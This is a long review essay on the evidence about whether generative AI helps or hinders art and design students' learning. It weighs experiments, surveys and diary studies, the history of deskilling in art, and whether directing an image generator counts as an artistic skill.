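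The results of the study closest to art also favour AI. Chandrasekera, Hosseini and Perera (2025), in *Can artificial intelligence support creativity in early design processes?*, randomly split 40 design students into two equal groups and asked them to design urban furniture, such as benches. One group had a tool that made images from text. Both groups then did a similar task without AI. Experienced professionals rated the designs without knowing whose they were, and the students who had used AI got higher ratings on both tasks.

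In an article that Stuff republished, Chandrasekera explains that both groups refined their ideas by hand or with design software, so the students with AI still did much of the work themselves. They also had generated pictures to respond to. These students found the unaided task less taxing than the other group did, but Chandrasekera warns that relying too much on AI could harm students' ability to solve problems on their own.

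Each group had only 20 students, and neither did a design task before one group got the AI. The AI group may have included better designers by chance, who would have done better on both tasks anyway. Both tasks also involved street furniture, so students could have reused ideas from the first in the second. Chandrasekera says the tool introduced unexpected natural shapes and textures, and a student could have used those again without having become a better designer.

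### Why the results disagree

In every experiment below, the comparison group did the same kind of task without AI.

| Task | People | Time before the unaided test | Result for people who had used AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses for objects, after seeing AI ideas | 460 in three groups | One minute | No detectable difference |
| Uses for objects, after seeing AI strategies | Same experiment | One minute | Less original |
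| Word puzzles, after seeing AI answers | 640 in three groups | One minute | No detectable difference |
| Word puzzles, after seeing AI hints | Same experiment | One minute | 10.6 points lower |
| Uses for objects and product problems, over five days | 61 | One day and one month | No worse, but ideas more alike |
| Fractions (repeated experiment) | 585 | None | d = −0.20 |
| Reading questions | 168 | None | d = −0.42 |
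| Cover letters | 2,238 in three groups | None, then one day | d = 0.38, then 0.41 |
| Street furniture | 40 | Next task | Better designs |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from how good the alternative to AI was. People who practised fractions without AI saw the correct solution whenever they made a mistake, so they could learn from it. People who practised writing cover letters without AI learned almost nothing. Even if AI teaches people the same amount in both cases, it can therefore look harmful compared with good practice and helpful compared with bad practice. Beginners in the arts also differ in what they would otherwise be doing. An image generator might replace an evening class for one person and painting at home without feedback for another.

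Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, sets out the same issue for tools that help people check facts. He defines the effect of practising with AI by comparison with another activity. In words, his formula is:

effect of AI practice = average later score after AI practice − average later score after the other activity

People are later tested on new material without the AI. In an invented example, they average 60 after practising with AI, 70 after practising alone and 50 after no practice. The effect of practising with AI is −10 compared with practising alone and +10 compared with not practising, though neither figure shows that anyone lost a skill. Using the generator leaves a teenager worse off if they would otherwise have drawn, but better off if they would otherwise have watched television.

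Of the experiments in the table, only the one on cover letters included people who skipped practice. The fractions experiments show that people who used AI did worse than people who practised, but can't show whether they did worse than if they had done neither.

The tasks also differ in how much a learner can work out from a finished answer. A learner can identify each of the principles behind a well-written letter by reading it. The answer 7/12 doesn't show how to subtract fractions, and a clever use for a tyre is little help in thinking of a use for a shoe. Lira and colleagues themselves doubt that examples would teach as much in mathematics or programming, where the final answer often doesn't show the process.

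Anyone can see the composition and colours of a generated picture, but not the steps an artist would take to make it. When a teacher can state the standard, as with perspective or the metre of a sonnet, a beginner might learn from AI examples much as people learned from the cover letters. It is less clear what she could learn from them about making a story moving, because nobody can give her a short list of principles to look for.

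Rewards may matter too. People had a reason to do well on the cover-letter test, while people who skipped fraction problems lost nothing. The cover-letter experiments therefore measured mostly ability, and the fractions experiments partly measured willingness to make an effort. AI could plausibly improve people's skills while making them less willing to use those skills.

### Effort and learning rate

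Lira and colleagues explain their results with a simple model. People put in less effort when they use AI, which tends to reduce learning. But AI may also improve the conditions in which they learn, for example by supplying good examples, so that they learn more from the effort they do make. They present the model as a diagram, without an equation. A simple way to write it is:

skill gained = effort × learning rate

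Here is an example with invented numbers. Two students spend a month learning to compose pictures. Ben works alone for 10 hours and gains 2 points of skill an hour. Ana uses AI and works for only 4 hours, but because she sees good versions of her own ideas, she gains 6 points an hour:

Ben: 10 × 2 = 20 points

Ana: 4 × 6 = 24 points

Ana works 40% as many hours as Ben but learns more, so she must learn more than 2.5 times as much per hour as he does.

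If Ana and Ben were learning to draw steady lines, looking at good examples might not help Ana at all. She would then learn at Ben's rate of 2 points an hour and gain 8 points in her 4 hours, compared with his 20. A student using this software could therefore get ahead in composition but fall behind in pen control.

Ana's learning rate may also change. She might learn a lot about composition from the first few examples and much less from later ones. If her rate had fallen from 6 to 4 by the sixth month, she would gain 16 points that month while Ben gained 20, and if it stayed at 4 she would eventually lose her lead. Researchers who ended the experiment after the first month would have found only that AI helps.

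In the model, people can put in less effort and still learn as much, because a higher learning rate can make up for the lost effort. Many critics of AI assume that less effort means less learning. But the model does not predict when AI will help. Nobody in these experiments measured the learning rate separately from the result, so the model can explain any result afterwards by assuming that the learning rate did or did not rise enough.

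Effort is also hard to define. In the first cover-letter experiment, the AI group spent about 11% less time but did about three quarters less typing. In the example-only experiment, people who only read a letter spent over two minutes less than people who practised with the tool, and learned as much. Effort seems to have made very little difference in that task. The same seems unlikely to be true of learning to draw hands.

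### From minutes to years

Riva and colleagues, who reviewed research up to October 2026, note that most of the evidence covers people's performance over minutes to weeks. People in the first cover-letter experiment practised for about four minutes, while the best violin students in Ericsson's Berlin study had practised alone for more than 100,000 times as long by the age of 18.

A short experiment can't detect harm to a skill that takes years to acquire. If 500 people drew hands for ten minutes while another 500 generated them with AI, neither group would draw hands noticeably better the next day, and a researcher could truthfully report that AI had made no difference. The experiments with fractions and cover letters avoided this problem by testing skills that adults can improve within a few minutes, but most of what an art student has to learn takes longer.

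Multiplying the effect of ten minutes with AI also won't give the effect of five years. Liu and colleagues, who studied people working on fractions, suggest that impatience might build up because each instant answer makes the next unaided attempt feel more of a burden. But it might instead fade within an hour once people knew that they had to manage alone. The benefits could shrink over time, since a person can learn the same five principles only once, or grow if a beginner who is pleased with her progress practises more.

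A few studies have lasted longer, though none concerned art. Trattner describes a working paper in which Strömberg and colleagues used 30 months of data on 26,811 Chinese secondary-school students. They estimate that taking up AI raised students' homework scores and lowered their closed-book exam scores. Critics of AI would expect this pattern, but the researchers did not assign AI use at random, so students who took it up may have differed in other ways from those who had not yet done so.

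Riva and colleagues describe a three-month randomised trial of 133 patent lawyers, a setting closer to an apprenticeship. Drafting a patent is skilled writing that people learn largely on the job. While the lawyers had AI, it improved the juniors' drafts more than the seniors'. On a later task without AI, the benefit was concentrated among the seniors, and the juniors showed no gain on average.

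## What has happened to art and design students who use AI?

Studies of real art courses follow students who use AI for weeks or months on graded work they care about, so they avoid some of the weaknesses of experiments that last a few minutes. But the students chose whether to use AI, and those who did may already have differed from their classmates. For example, a student who uses an image generator because she can't draw hands would probably draw them worse than her classmates even if she had never used one.

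### A course project with and without AI

Shen, Lee and He (2026), in *Generative AI in creative education*, studied four classes in character design and animation concept design at a Chinese university. The students made projects on traditional themes such as historical artefacts, and 133 of them answered a questionnaire afterwards. Two instructors, who did not see the questionnaire answers, gave each finished project separate scores out of 20 for creativity, aesthetic quality, technique, authorship and completion. Shen and colleagues also had an earlier grade for each student, the average of their daily work and mid-term marks.

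They distinguish between two ways of using AI. In assistive use, it helps students find ideas and references, revise, organise the work or learn a technique. In content-generative use, material from the AI ends up in the finished piece. A student who asks a chatbot how a suit of armour fastened and then draws it herself is using AI assistively, while one who puts AI-generated armour on her character is using AI content. On average, students estimated that AI had provided 20% of the support for their process and 12% of the content of their work.

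The two were strongly correlated (r = 0.73), which makes their effects hard to separate. The answers were also inconsistent. Only 74 students said they had used AI, but 92 gave a figure above zero for AI help or AI content, so at least 18 of the supposed non-users had apparently used it. This would tend to make users and non-users look more alike than they were.

Shen and colleagues first estimated an equation that, in words, is roughly:

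final mark = constant + a × used AI + b × % AI help + c × % AI content + d × earlier grade + background + error

Here a, b and c show how the final mark varied with AI use among students with the same earlier grade. None differed reliably from zero, for the total or for any of the five separate marks. The earlier grade predicted the final mark much more strongly. Other things being equal, students whose earlier grade was one standard deviation higher finished 0.46 standard deviations higher on average.

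They also compared each AI user with a non-user who seemed about equally likely to use AI, judging by earlier grades, experience with AI, year, major, gender and type of work. In a second analysis, they kept all the students and gave more weight to those whose choice to use or not use AI was unusual for someone like them. The table shows how far AI users scored above or below non-users, with 95% confidence intervals.

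| Outcome | Scale | Matched comparison | Weighted comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final total | 0 to 100 | −1.58 (−4.30 to 0.95) | −1.09 (−4.03 to 2.06) |
| Authorship | 0 to 20 | −1.27 (−1.89 to −0.74) | −1.01 (−1.65 to −0.34) |
| Feeling supported | 1 to 5 | 0.36 (0.17 to 0.54) | 0.30 (0.03 to 0.59) |
| Feeling that skills would transfer | 1 to 5 | 0.49 (0.34 to 0.64) | 0.38 (0.11 to 0.64) |

AI users felt better supported and more able to apply their learning elsewhere, but they did not get higher marks. The evidence about their feelings is weaker than the evidence about their marks, because in the separate equations for those feelings, no link with AI use remained statistically significant after Shen and colleagues corrected for the number of links they tested.

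The finding that marks did not improve is also compatible with harm. The intervals include a drop of 4 points, which would be a medium effect because final totals had a standard deviation of about 8. The largest gain that either interval includes is smaller, at about 2 points.

Most of the small gap in the totals comes from the authorship mark. The total is the sum of the five marks, so in the matched comparison the other four together differed by only about 0.3 points out of 80. The instructors apparently found AI users' projects about as creative, attractive, skilful and complete as other students', but less recognisably the student's own.

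The lower authorship marks don't show that AI users had less skill. The instructors were looking for visible signs of the student's intentions and decisions, and someone who rejected thirty generated dragons and repainted the thirty-first may have left few such signs. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the pictures may have looked AI-made, so the instructors could have guessed who had used AI. Authorship marks averaged 19.4 among the 66 students who reported no AI content, 19.0 among the 40 who reported up to 20%, and 17.3 among the 27 who reported more. These averages aren't adjusted for earlier grades, but they suggest that heavy use of AI content lowered the marks. The same 27 students felt the most supported, averaging 4.0 out of 5, compared with 3.3 for those who reported no AI content.

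All of these marks measure assisted performance, so the study can't show whether AI users had learned less than their classmates. It does suggest that AI gave these students little advantage even while they were using it.

### What earlier grades can and can't rule out

Adjusting for earlier grades answers the simplest objection, that weaker students chose AI and would have done badly anyway, but it can't account for differences that grades don't record. Suppose two students averaged 90 before the project, then one lost two weeks to flu and generated her backgrounds with AI to meet the deadline. If her project seems less personal than her classmate's, the flu is partly responsible, but the adjusted comparison would still count the whole difference as an effect of AI. A taste for polished commercial illustration could also distort the comparison, by making a student more likely to use AI and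 less likely to make work an instructor considers personal.

The adjustment could also hide harm from AI. Some students may already have been using AI when they earned their marks for daily work and the mid-term. If it had already kept them from learning to draw well, those marks would be lower too, and the adjustment would treat that as a difference that existed before they used AI.

The earlier grades are also a crude measure of ability, because half the students had averaged 92 or more out of 100, and two students with 95 could differ a lot. The matched comparison paired the 74 users with only 30 non-users, some of them several times, so a few unusual non-users could have shifted the result.

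### Two weeks of diaries

A diary study avoids some of these problems by comparing each student with herself on other days. Li, Yang and Bao (2026), in *How generative AI becomes embedded in design learning*, sent 260 Chinese design students a questionnaire on the evenings of 14 teaching days. The students rated how much they had used AI for their design work that day and how confident they felt about it. They completed nearly 98% of the questionnaires.

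When students used AI more than usual one day, they tended to be slightly more confident on the next teaching day (β = 0.043, 95% credible interval 0.006 to 0.077). They also tended to use AI more after days of higher confidence (β = 0.059). Both effects are tiny. Judging by the spread of the answers, an increase of one standard deviation in a student's AI use predicted a rise in confidence of about 0.04 points on a seven-point scale.

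Students who generally used AI more were also generally more confident, with a correlation of 0.32. The correlation between the same student's AI use and confidence on a given day was only 0.04. AI may make students more confident, but it seems at least as likely that confident students are readier to try new tools. If AI were the main reason for the first correlation, a student's confidence should rise noticeably on days when she uses it more, unless the effect takes much longer to build up.

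Students who reported more everyday hassles, such as time pressure and trouble with coursework, used AI more on average but were less confident. The link between AI use and later confidence was also stronger for these students. AI may be especially reassuring to students who are struggling, which could be a benefit, but Li and colleagues warn that superficial use might raise confidence without improving design ability. Their questions did not distinguish students who compared and reworked the AI's suggestions from those who copied them.

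### Surveys of confidence and engagement

Students who use AI more tend to describe themselves as more creative. Zhang and Xing (2026), in *Pedagogical GenAI use and self-reported creative cognition in art education*, surveyed 389 design students at a university in Busan, South Korea, three times, about two weeks apart. They asked first about AI use in coursework, then about creative confidence and anxiety over AI, and finally about engagement and creative thinking. Students who reported more AI use were later more confident (β = 0.489), somewhat less anxious (β = −0.191) and more likely to say they generated and combined ideas (β = 0.456 in total).

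Zhang and Xing asked students about AI use first and confidence later, which is only limited evidence that AI use raised confidence. They did not measure confidence at the start, so the confident students may have been just as confident before they used AI. Their coefficient of 0.489 describes differences between students. The Chinese diaries suggest that such differences can be large even when using more AI barely changes a student's confidence from one day to the next.

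Han and Cao (2026), in *Learning engagement and creative self-beliefs in generative AI-supported design education*, conducted a one-time survey of 829 art and design undergraduates in China. Students who thought they were good at prompting also said they were more engaged in their courses (β = 0.54), and more engaged students were more confident in their creativity (β = 0.62). How often students used AI was almost unrelated to how engaged they said they were (r = −0.02). This is weak evidence against the fear that frequent users stop caring about their courses, although everyone surveyed had some experience of learning with AI.

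Han and Cao also asked about four kinds of dependence: letting AI think in one's place, struggling to control one's use, delegating tasks for efficiency, and feeling uneasy without it. Only the first clearly weakened the link between prompting and engagement. The coefficient for that link was 0.61 among students who relied little on AI to think for them and 0.30 among those who relied on it a lot, but this difference accounted for only 1.5% of the variation in engagement. Students who feel able to direct the software may use that ability less in their courses if they mostly ask for ready-made answers. A survey at a single point in time can't establish this, because students might have started asking for ready-made answers after losing interest.

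Zhang and Xu (2025), in *Aesthetic Experience and Educational Value in Co-creating Art with Generative AI*, surveyed 112 people, most of them university students. About 71% thought that working with AI developed critical judgment, and 36% thought it improved practical skills such as composition. These opinions fit the idea that AI might help taste more than craft, but only 39 of the respondents were studying an arts subject, and the study tested neither ability.

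### Why confidence is not skill

One of the statements in the diaries was "Today, I believe I can complete my design learning tasks." A student who couldn't draw the chair that a task required could still agree with this and be right, because she could complete the task with an image generator. To learn about her own skill, Li and colleagues would have had to ask how well she could do the task without AI, and then check her answer.

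In the study by Shen and colleagues, students' feelings were almost unrelated to their marks. The correlation with the final total was 0.06 for feeling supported, 0.03 for feeling that skills would transfer and 0.02 for confidence in the quality of the work. Marks that bunch near the top make correlations look weaker, but these were so close to zero that students' sense of having learned did not help predict their marks.

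Students' ratings of their own creativity are also hard to interpret because their standards can change along with their ability. A student who has spent a month looking at good posters may draw better ones and like them less, as often happens with children's drawings as they get older. A student who looks only at her own polished AI images might become more satisfied without improving. If both rate their creativity at 5 out of 7, you can't tell from the ratings which of them has learned something. Zhang and Xing accept that students who report generating and combining ideas may partly be reporting how competent they feel.

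Confidence could still affect skill later by keeping a discouraged beginner working long enough to improve, but the evidence for this is thin. Shen and colleagues asked students whether they wanted to continue their creative work, and AI users were hardly more inclined to do so than non-users (β = 0.04). However, that estimate controlled for how far students felt they had made the creative process their own. If AI encourages people by giving them that feeling, the estimate would leave out some of that effect.

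### What art teachers and beginners report

Teachers can observe how pupils use AI instead of relying on questionnaires. *Exploring the Usage of Generative AI for Group Project-Based Offline Art Courses* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes a study with two experienced art teachers and 132 elementary-school pupils in China. In one class, groups of children designed and built dragons from a Chinese legend, using an image generator and later a chatbot. One group didn't know how to do the eyes until they saw blue ones in a generated picture. Another asked how to make a dragon's head out of newspaper. The software could supply ideas or instructions, but the children still had to build the dragons themselves.

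The researchers then gave six groups of older pupils a tool that combined the chatbot and the image generator, while ten other groups worked without it. All the groups spent one lesson making posters of a future city. Pupils with the tool were more satisfied with the lesson, rating it 6.6 out of 7 on average, against 5.5 for the others. They did not feel they had expressed more creativity (5.3 against 5.5, a difference that could be due to chance). Some of the satisfaction may have come from novelty, since the tool was unfamiliar and the pupils used it for only one lesson. The researchers compared the pupils' opinions of the lesson but not their posters.

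One of the teachers, who had taught art for ten years, said that the image generator gave a starting point to children who drew poorly or had few ideas. She thought it acceptable for these children to imitate generated pictures, because this could train their basic skills, but she expected able children to come up with something of their own. The teachers also worried that pupils would miss the learning altogether in projects they could finish with unaltered generated material.

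Her distinction makes sense if the weaker children copy the pictures by hand rather than glue printouts to their posters, as the students in Ishibashi and Okada's experiment copied an artist's pictures by hand. But these teachers saw pupils use AI in only a handful of lessons, so they could notice whether a child got started but not whether she drew better a year later.

In the interviews and workshops for *Exploring Opportunities to Support Novice Visual Artists' Inspiration and Ideation*, beginners described the possible harms in more detail. One generated a picture of a character and found that it displaced the character they had imagined, who had a much rounder face. They wished they had put their own version into words first. A teacher marking the finished picture could not have noticed this loss. Another participant feared that faulty anatomy in AI reference images would damage their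 knowledge of real bodies.

The researchers also showed participants a tool that turns a finished picture into a video of how someone might have painted it. Such a video could in principle show the steps that a generated image leaves out. But several participants found that the tool mostly revealed the finished picture one part at a time, while a person would begin with gesture and construction and add shading and detail later. A beginner who trusted the video could learn a method that painters don't use.

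The same people also described help they wanted from AI. One would have liked a warning that an arm was in the wrong perspective before colouring and shading it. Another suggested that AI should comment on subjects with right answers, such as anatomy, but not judge style. Only three of the 13 people interviewed named an AI tool they had used, so these are mostly the hopes and fears of people who had not relied on one. People who are happy to let AI draw for them may not think of themselves as novice artists, and would be unlikely to volunteer for such a study.

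### The missing study

None of these researchers compared the unaided work of art students who had learned with AI to that of similar students who had learned without it. In a proper test, researchers would randomly assign classes to learn with or without AI from the start of their training. All the students would draw a seated person from life and a scene from imagination, by hand and without AI, at the start and every year until they graduated. They could also judge unfamiliar pictures each time, as a test of taste.

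Judges would see the drawings from all years mixed together, without names or dates, so they couldn't favor final-year students. They would also be less able than the instructors in Shen and colleagues' study to guess who had used AI, because none of the drawings would contain generated material.

The study would have to be large. A common rule of thumb gives the number of people needed for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d:

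people in each group ≈ 16 / d²

For d = 0.3, the researchers would need about 178 students in each group, or about 267 at the start if a third left before the end. They would need even more if they assigned whole classes to groups, because classmates share a teacher and tend to resemble one another.

Students who drop out can also distort a comparison between groups with and without AI. Suppose AI did no harm to anyone's drawing but encouraged weak students to stay on the course. The group without AI would lose more of its weakest students, so the average score of those who remained would be higher, and AI would appear to have made people worse at drawing. To avoid this error, the researchers would have to find the students who left and test them too.

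The hardest part of a long-term comparison might be finding students willing to avoid AI for years. In Han and Cao's survey, 22% used it daily and only 5% used it less than once a week. Students whose course banned it could still use it at home. Researchers could instead compare drawings by today's students with drawings students made before these tools existed, but teaching and admissions may have changed since then.

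A more practical version would let one group use AI from the first week and ask the other to wait until the second year. This would test Cheng's advice to become an artist first, because the students would differ mainly in how much they had learned before they started using AI. It could not show what happens to people who never use AI.

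## Is directing an AI an artistic skill in its own right?

Testing art students by having them draw without AI assumes that artists still need to draw. Some defenders of the tools disagree, arguing that skill has moved from drawing by hand to deciding what to ask for, choosing among the results, combining parts of them and asking for changes. Suppose a designer is making a poster for a jazz festival with an image generator. She decides on an empty chair under a spotlight instead of the usual trumpet. She rejects thirty versions, puts the chair from one picture into the light of another, and has the software thin the smoke until the title is legible. A drawing test would not measure how well she did any of this.

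If directing an AI is an artistic skill, beginners who use generators may be learning that skill instead of drawing. The claim that nothing equivalent replaces the lost practice would then be false for them, provided they can become good at directing without learning to draw first.

### Artists who did not make their own work

The idea that an artist can choose an object instead of making one is more than a century old. In 1917 Marcel Duchamp submitted a urinal, under the name R. Mutt, to a New York exhibition open to any artist who paid six dollars. The organisers did not show it. L.A. Louver's *100 year anniversary of Marcel Duchamp's "Fountain"* reprints a defence of it from *The Blind Man*, a magazine Duchamp helped edit. According to the defence, it did not matter whether Mutt had made the fountain with his own hands, because "He CHOSE it". Manufactured objects that artists present as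 art became known as readymades.

By the late 1960s, sculptors could also have firms build very large works to their designs. Child's *Dematerialisation, Contracted Labour and Art Fabrication* describes these firms. One of them, Gemini G.E.L., built Claes Oldenburg's moving sculpture of an ice bag, which measured 18 feet by 16, for the 1970 World's Fair in Osaka.

The Australian artist Ian Burn painted, and he also spent five years as a carpenter and ten in picture-framing factories. But in 1968 he made a book with a photocopier. He copied a blank sheet, then copied the copy, and so on a hundred times, so that the machine's scratches and specks built up from page to page. Charnley's *Carpenter of the Predicate* describes how Burn later came to see the loss of skill in art as a problem.

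Burn set out this view in a 1981 essay. In *Systematically Altered Photographs 1968*, Kilby counts the essay among the earliest theories of deskilling in art. Burn apparently drew on Harry Braverman, who had argued that managers in factories and offices took over the planning of work and left employees with simple tasks. Burn thought that artists who supervised the making of their work had come to resemble these managers. Deskilling in this sense affects a whole art, not just one expert who is out of practice. Burn objected to it because skills are "not merely manual dexterity but forms of knowledge". For example, someone who learns to paint a face in light and shade also learns what earlier painters worked out about faces.

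The art historian Benjamin Buchloh took a more favourable view of the same change, because artists who gave up handicraft took up intellectual skills. Roberts (2007), in *The Intangibilities of Form*, similarly argues that deskilling makes factory workers less capable but not artists, because artists now show their skill in the ideas behind a work. He still thinks manual skill has a role. Two members of Art & Language, Burn's former group, were more critical. In a 2011 essay with a collaborator, they wrote that artists had mostly moved from making things themselves to "an overwhelming dependence on the craft-skill of others". People who use image generators are similarly dependent, since the software learned from pictures that other people made.

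This history gives defenders of AI a good precedent for calling people artists even if they did not physically make the work. But Duchamp painted before he chose a urinal, and Burn painted before he used a photocopier. Both had the older skills when they set them aside, so their careers can't show what happens to a beginner who starts by choosing things rather than making them.

### Directors and people who commission pictures

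McLennan (2025), in *Making the Creative Turn*, draws the more familiar comparison with film. He points out that a television director doesn't need to know how photons make moving images, only that the camera works. He expects AI to spare composers years of learning to orchestrate, and he thinks that when a tool makes something special commonplace, people usually raise their standards. He concedes there is a loss, which he compares to missing the scenery when flying from Seattle to New York.

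The photon example is too easy, because camera operators don't need to know the physics either. A director does need to know what a longer lens or a later cut will do to a scene. Some learn this by shooting and editing, and others by working beside people who do. A beginner with an image generator has no cinematographer to tell her that the shot won't work.

Sanderson argues that directing a work is not the same as making it. Winter Is Coming's *Brandon Sanderson has 'a bone to pick' with AI 'artists'* describes a video in which he shows a picture by the illustrator Ben McSweeney. Sanderson commissioned the picture and pushed McSweeney on it, but says he would never name himself as its artist. "Being an art director does not give you ownership over the piece," he says, and no amount of refining prompts changes that.

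Defenders can accept most of Sanderson's argument. He is arguing about who deserves credit for a picture, and art direction can be a skill even if the illustrator gets all the credit. Film directors also pose a problem for his argument, because audiences treat a film as the director's work even though other people act in it, light it and cut it. And McSweeney has a claim to the picture because he drew it, but no illustrator draws the picture when someone uses a generator. The comparison therefore doesn't settle whether the artist is the user, the people whose pictures trained the software, or nobody.

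How much the user decides seems to matter more than the job title. A film director can choose the colour of a curtain or the length of a pause, while someone who types "a dragon on a cliff" and keeps the first result has decided almost nothing. But Sanderson's example is strong on the question of what people learn, because a novelist could commission illustrations for twenty years and become very good at it without learning to draw a hand.

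### Is prompting a skill?

Early research suggested that people had to learn to write good prompts. *The Creativity of Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) found that in the community around the image generator Midjourney, some novices failed with very long prompts while other users got beautiful pictures from short ones. In *Prompting AI Art* (2023), Oppenlaender, Linder and Silvennoinen tested 227 people in 2022, when few had heard of such software. In the first of three studies, participants could tell fairly well which prompts would produce attractive pictures. In the second, 125 people wrote prompts for artworks without seeing the results. They described scenes richly, but almost none added the keywords that practised users relied on to control style. Fifty of them then saw their pictures and revised their prompts, but the pictures did not improve significantly.

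Oppenlaender and colleagues conclude that prompting is a skill people must acquire. However, their participants had only one round of revision, which is very little practice, and much of what they lacked had little to do with art. Practised users added phrases such as "trending on artstation", a reference to a website where artists post their work. Knowing that such a phrase helps is specific to one generation of software and can become useless when the next one comes out.

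Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, studied how people adjust to better software. In December 2023, they gave each participant a target picture and asked them to make at least ten attempts to reproduce it within 25 minutes. The best fifth won a bonus. The 1,893 people in the analysis used either the image generator DALL-E 2 or its successor, DALL-E 3, without knowing which.

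People using DALL-E 3 got closer to the target than people using DALL-E 2. To find out why, the researchers also ran the prompts that people had written for DALL-E 2 through DALL-E 3. This produced 51% of the improvement. The other 49% came from people writing different prompts once they saw what the better model could do. In a third group, a language model silently rewrote people's prompts before DALL-E 3 received them, which removed 58% of the improvement. The rewriting model could not see the target, so it could not match the details it added to the target.

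What users ask for therefore matters. But people at all levels of skill adapted by trial and error within a single session, which suggests that the basics of prompting take minutes to learn. The task also left out the hardest part of directing, which is coming up with the idea, as the poster designer did in thinking of the empty chair. Participants had the target in front of them.

### Professional artists against laypeople

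Eisenmann, Karjus and colleagues (2025), in *Expertise Elevates AI Usage*, tested whether older artistic skills carry over to directing an AI. They recruited 50 professional visual artists, who had worked for 22 years on average, and 49 laypeople with similar education and the same mix of native and non-native English speakers. Everyone used the image generator Stable Diffusion XL Turbo and had two minutes and 30 words for each prompt. The software produced four pictures, and the participant picked one.

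In four trials, participants tried to copy a reference picture as closely as possible. In another four, they were given the start of a prompt, such as "A photo of a gray classic Mini Cooper", and tried to finish it so that the resulting picture was as different from the reference as possible. A program scored how similar each picture was to the reference, with 1 meaning identical.

The artists did better at both tasks. Their copies scored 0.03 higher for similarity than the laypeople's (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.04), and their creative pictures scored 0.02 lower (0.002 to 0.04), which was better in that task. The gaps are small in absolute terms, and Eisenmann and colleagues describe the laypeople as only a small step behind. But most people's scores were close together, so relative to the spread the researchers report, the artists' lead was around d = 0.7 or 0.8 in copying and 0.4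 in the creative task. With that lead in copying, the average artist would do better than at least three quarters of the laypeople. People looking at the pictures might not notice the difference, though, because a typical copy already scored about 0.9.

The artists were no better at choosing the best of the four pictures. This is only weak evidence against the idea that they have better taste, because the four were usually so alike that the choice mattered little. The creative task also rewarded only difference, so a dull picture could beat a good one.

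Participants' self-rated experience with AI did not reliably predict how well they did. This is some evidence against the view that directing AI is a separate skill that people gain by doing it. However, a four-point self-rating is a crude measure, and few participants could have had years of practice with such new software.

### Meeting a brief and keeping a design

A client usually wants a picture for a particular purpose. In a small study, *The Unseen Hand* (2025), Canossa, Toender and colleagues asked students from a design school and a technical university to generate concept art of a "brutalist medieval castle". Experts from the company that helped set the brief rated the results. Juul, a co-author, reports in *Do Visual Designers Generate Better AI Pictures* that the two groups' pictures were equally attractive, but the design students were much better at fulfilling the brief. They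 also used a larger vocabulary and tried more varied prompts.

This result fits the reply that AI changes which skills matter. The software made everyone's images look polished, and the students differed in whether they noticed that an attractive castle wasn't brutalist.

Some tools start from a sketch instead of a sentence, so drawing skill might matter more directly. In *Is High Sketching Proficiency Still an Advantage*, Islas Munoz, Lozano Robledo and Novoa Munoz (2025) gave six people three hours to design a four-seat autonomous vehicle for the cities of 2040. Participants sketched the vehicle by hand, used an AI tool called Vizcom to turn the sketch into a realistic picture and a rough 3D model, drew over the result, and refined it with AI again.

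Three of the five participants without training in vehicle sketching largely lost their own designs, and most features of their final designs came from the software. Islas Munoz and colleagues call this role "designer-curator". The other two kept their designs, as did the one trained sketcher. But one of these two untrained participants had drawn the proportions badly in her first sketch, and the same faults appeared in her final proposal.

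The researchers conclude that sketching is still valuable, but they have very little evidence for this. The only trained sketcher was one of the researchers, who presumably knew what the study was looking for. The untrained people who kept their designs appear to have been fourth-year students, while the paper's example of someone who lost a design is a first-year, so general design experience may have mattered more than drawing. No outside expert had yet rated the vehicles, so a curator's car might have been the better one. The study is more useful for showing how a weak sketch can cause trouble, since the software fills in whatever the drawing leaves unclear, such as where the roof ends.

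### Why this is difficult for both sides

If training in art makes people better at directing AI, that weakens the defenders' reply. Directing would be a real skill, but it would draw on the older craft, and today's users could be relying on training that the next generation won't get. For example, an art director who spent ten years drawing figures might see at once that a generated shoulder is in the wrong place, while her assistant, who has only ever used a generator, misses it. When she retires, the studio may have nobody who can spot such errors.

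These experiments also pose a problem for the critics, whose argument depends on the missing craft making a difference. The laypeople weren't far behind, and the technical students' castles were just as attractive. If craft does improve AI work, beginners also have a practical reason to learn it. For example, the assistant might take up figure drawing after a client rejects a third image because of a crooked shoulder.

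It is also unclear whether the trained people were using craft. In the experiment by Eisenmann and colleagues, artists seemed more likely to specify a style, and specifying a style was associated with better scores. But people can learn the names and looks of styles from books and museums. Neither that experiment nor the castle experiment included people who know a great deal about pictures but don't make them, such as curators. If curators directed AI as well as painters did, directing would depend on knowledge of art that people can get without making it.

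The artists may also have differed from other people before their training. Eisenmann and colleagues cite research in which art students beat other students at visual tasks that involved no drawing, and they suggest that artists' advantage in seeing carries over to using AI. But people who see unusually well may be more likely to become artists. In Schlegel's study, students' perception did not measurably improve during three months of art classes, which gives this explanation some support.

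Matching the groups on education and language could not remove such differences, or differences in motivation. About a fifth of the artists turned down their payment because they were more interested in the experiment than in the money. Most of the artists also came from the professional network of one of the researchers, an artist who had made all eight reference pictures. They may have found his pictures easier to describe because they shared his tastes and vocabulary.

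A fairer test would give the same prompting task to art school applicants and repeat it three years later. Comparing those who narrowly got in with those who were narrowly rejected would help separate the effect of the training from what the applicants could already do.

### Will better models shrink the advantage?

Jahani and colleagues offer a simple model of how software and skill combine. The quality of a picture depends on the ability of the software (θ), the user's skill at prompting (s) and the user's effort (x):

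quality = 1 − e^(−θ × s × x)

If each unit of effort costs the user k, someone who stops when further effort is no longer worth it ends up with:

final quality = 1 − k / (θ × s)

Here is an example with invented numbers, in which k is 0.1:

| | Skilled user (s = 0.8) | Unskilled user (s = 0.4) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker software (θ = 0.5) | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Better software (θ = 1) | 0.875 | 0.75 | 0.125 |

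Doubling the software's ability halves the gap between the users. Jahani and colleagues also write that better software makes people put in more effort, but their formula implies this only when effort is burdensome compared with what it achieves. In the example, the skilled user puts in 25% less effort with the better software. If so, people might get less practice even at directing the AI.

The gap has to close in this model because quality cannot rise above 1. That limit makes sense for copying a target, since a copy can't be better than perfect. The quality of an original poster has no such limit, and even if software carried out every request perfectly, someone with a dull idea would still get a dull poster.

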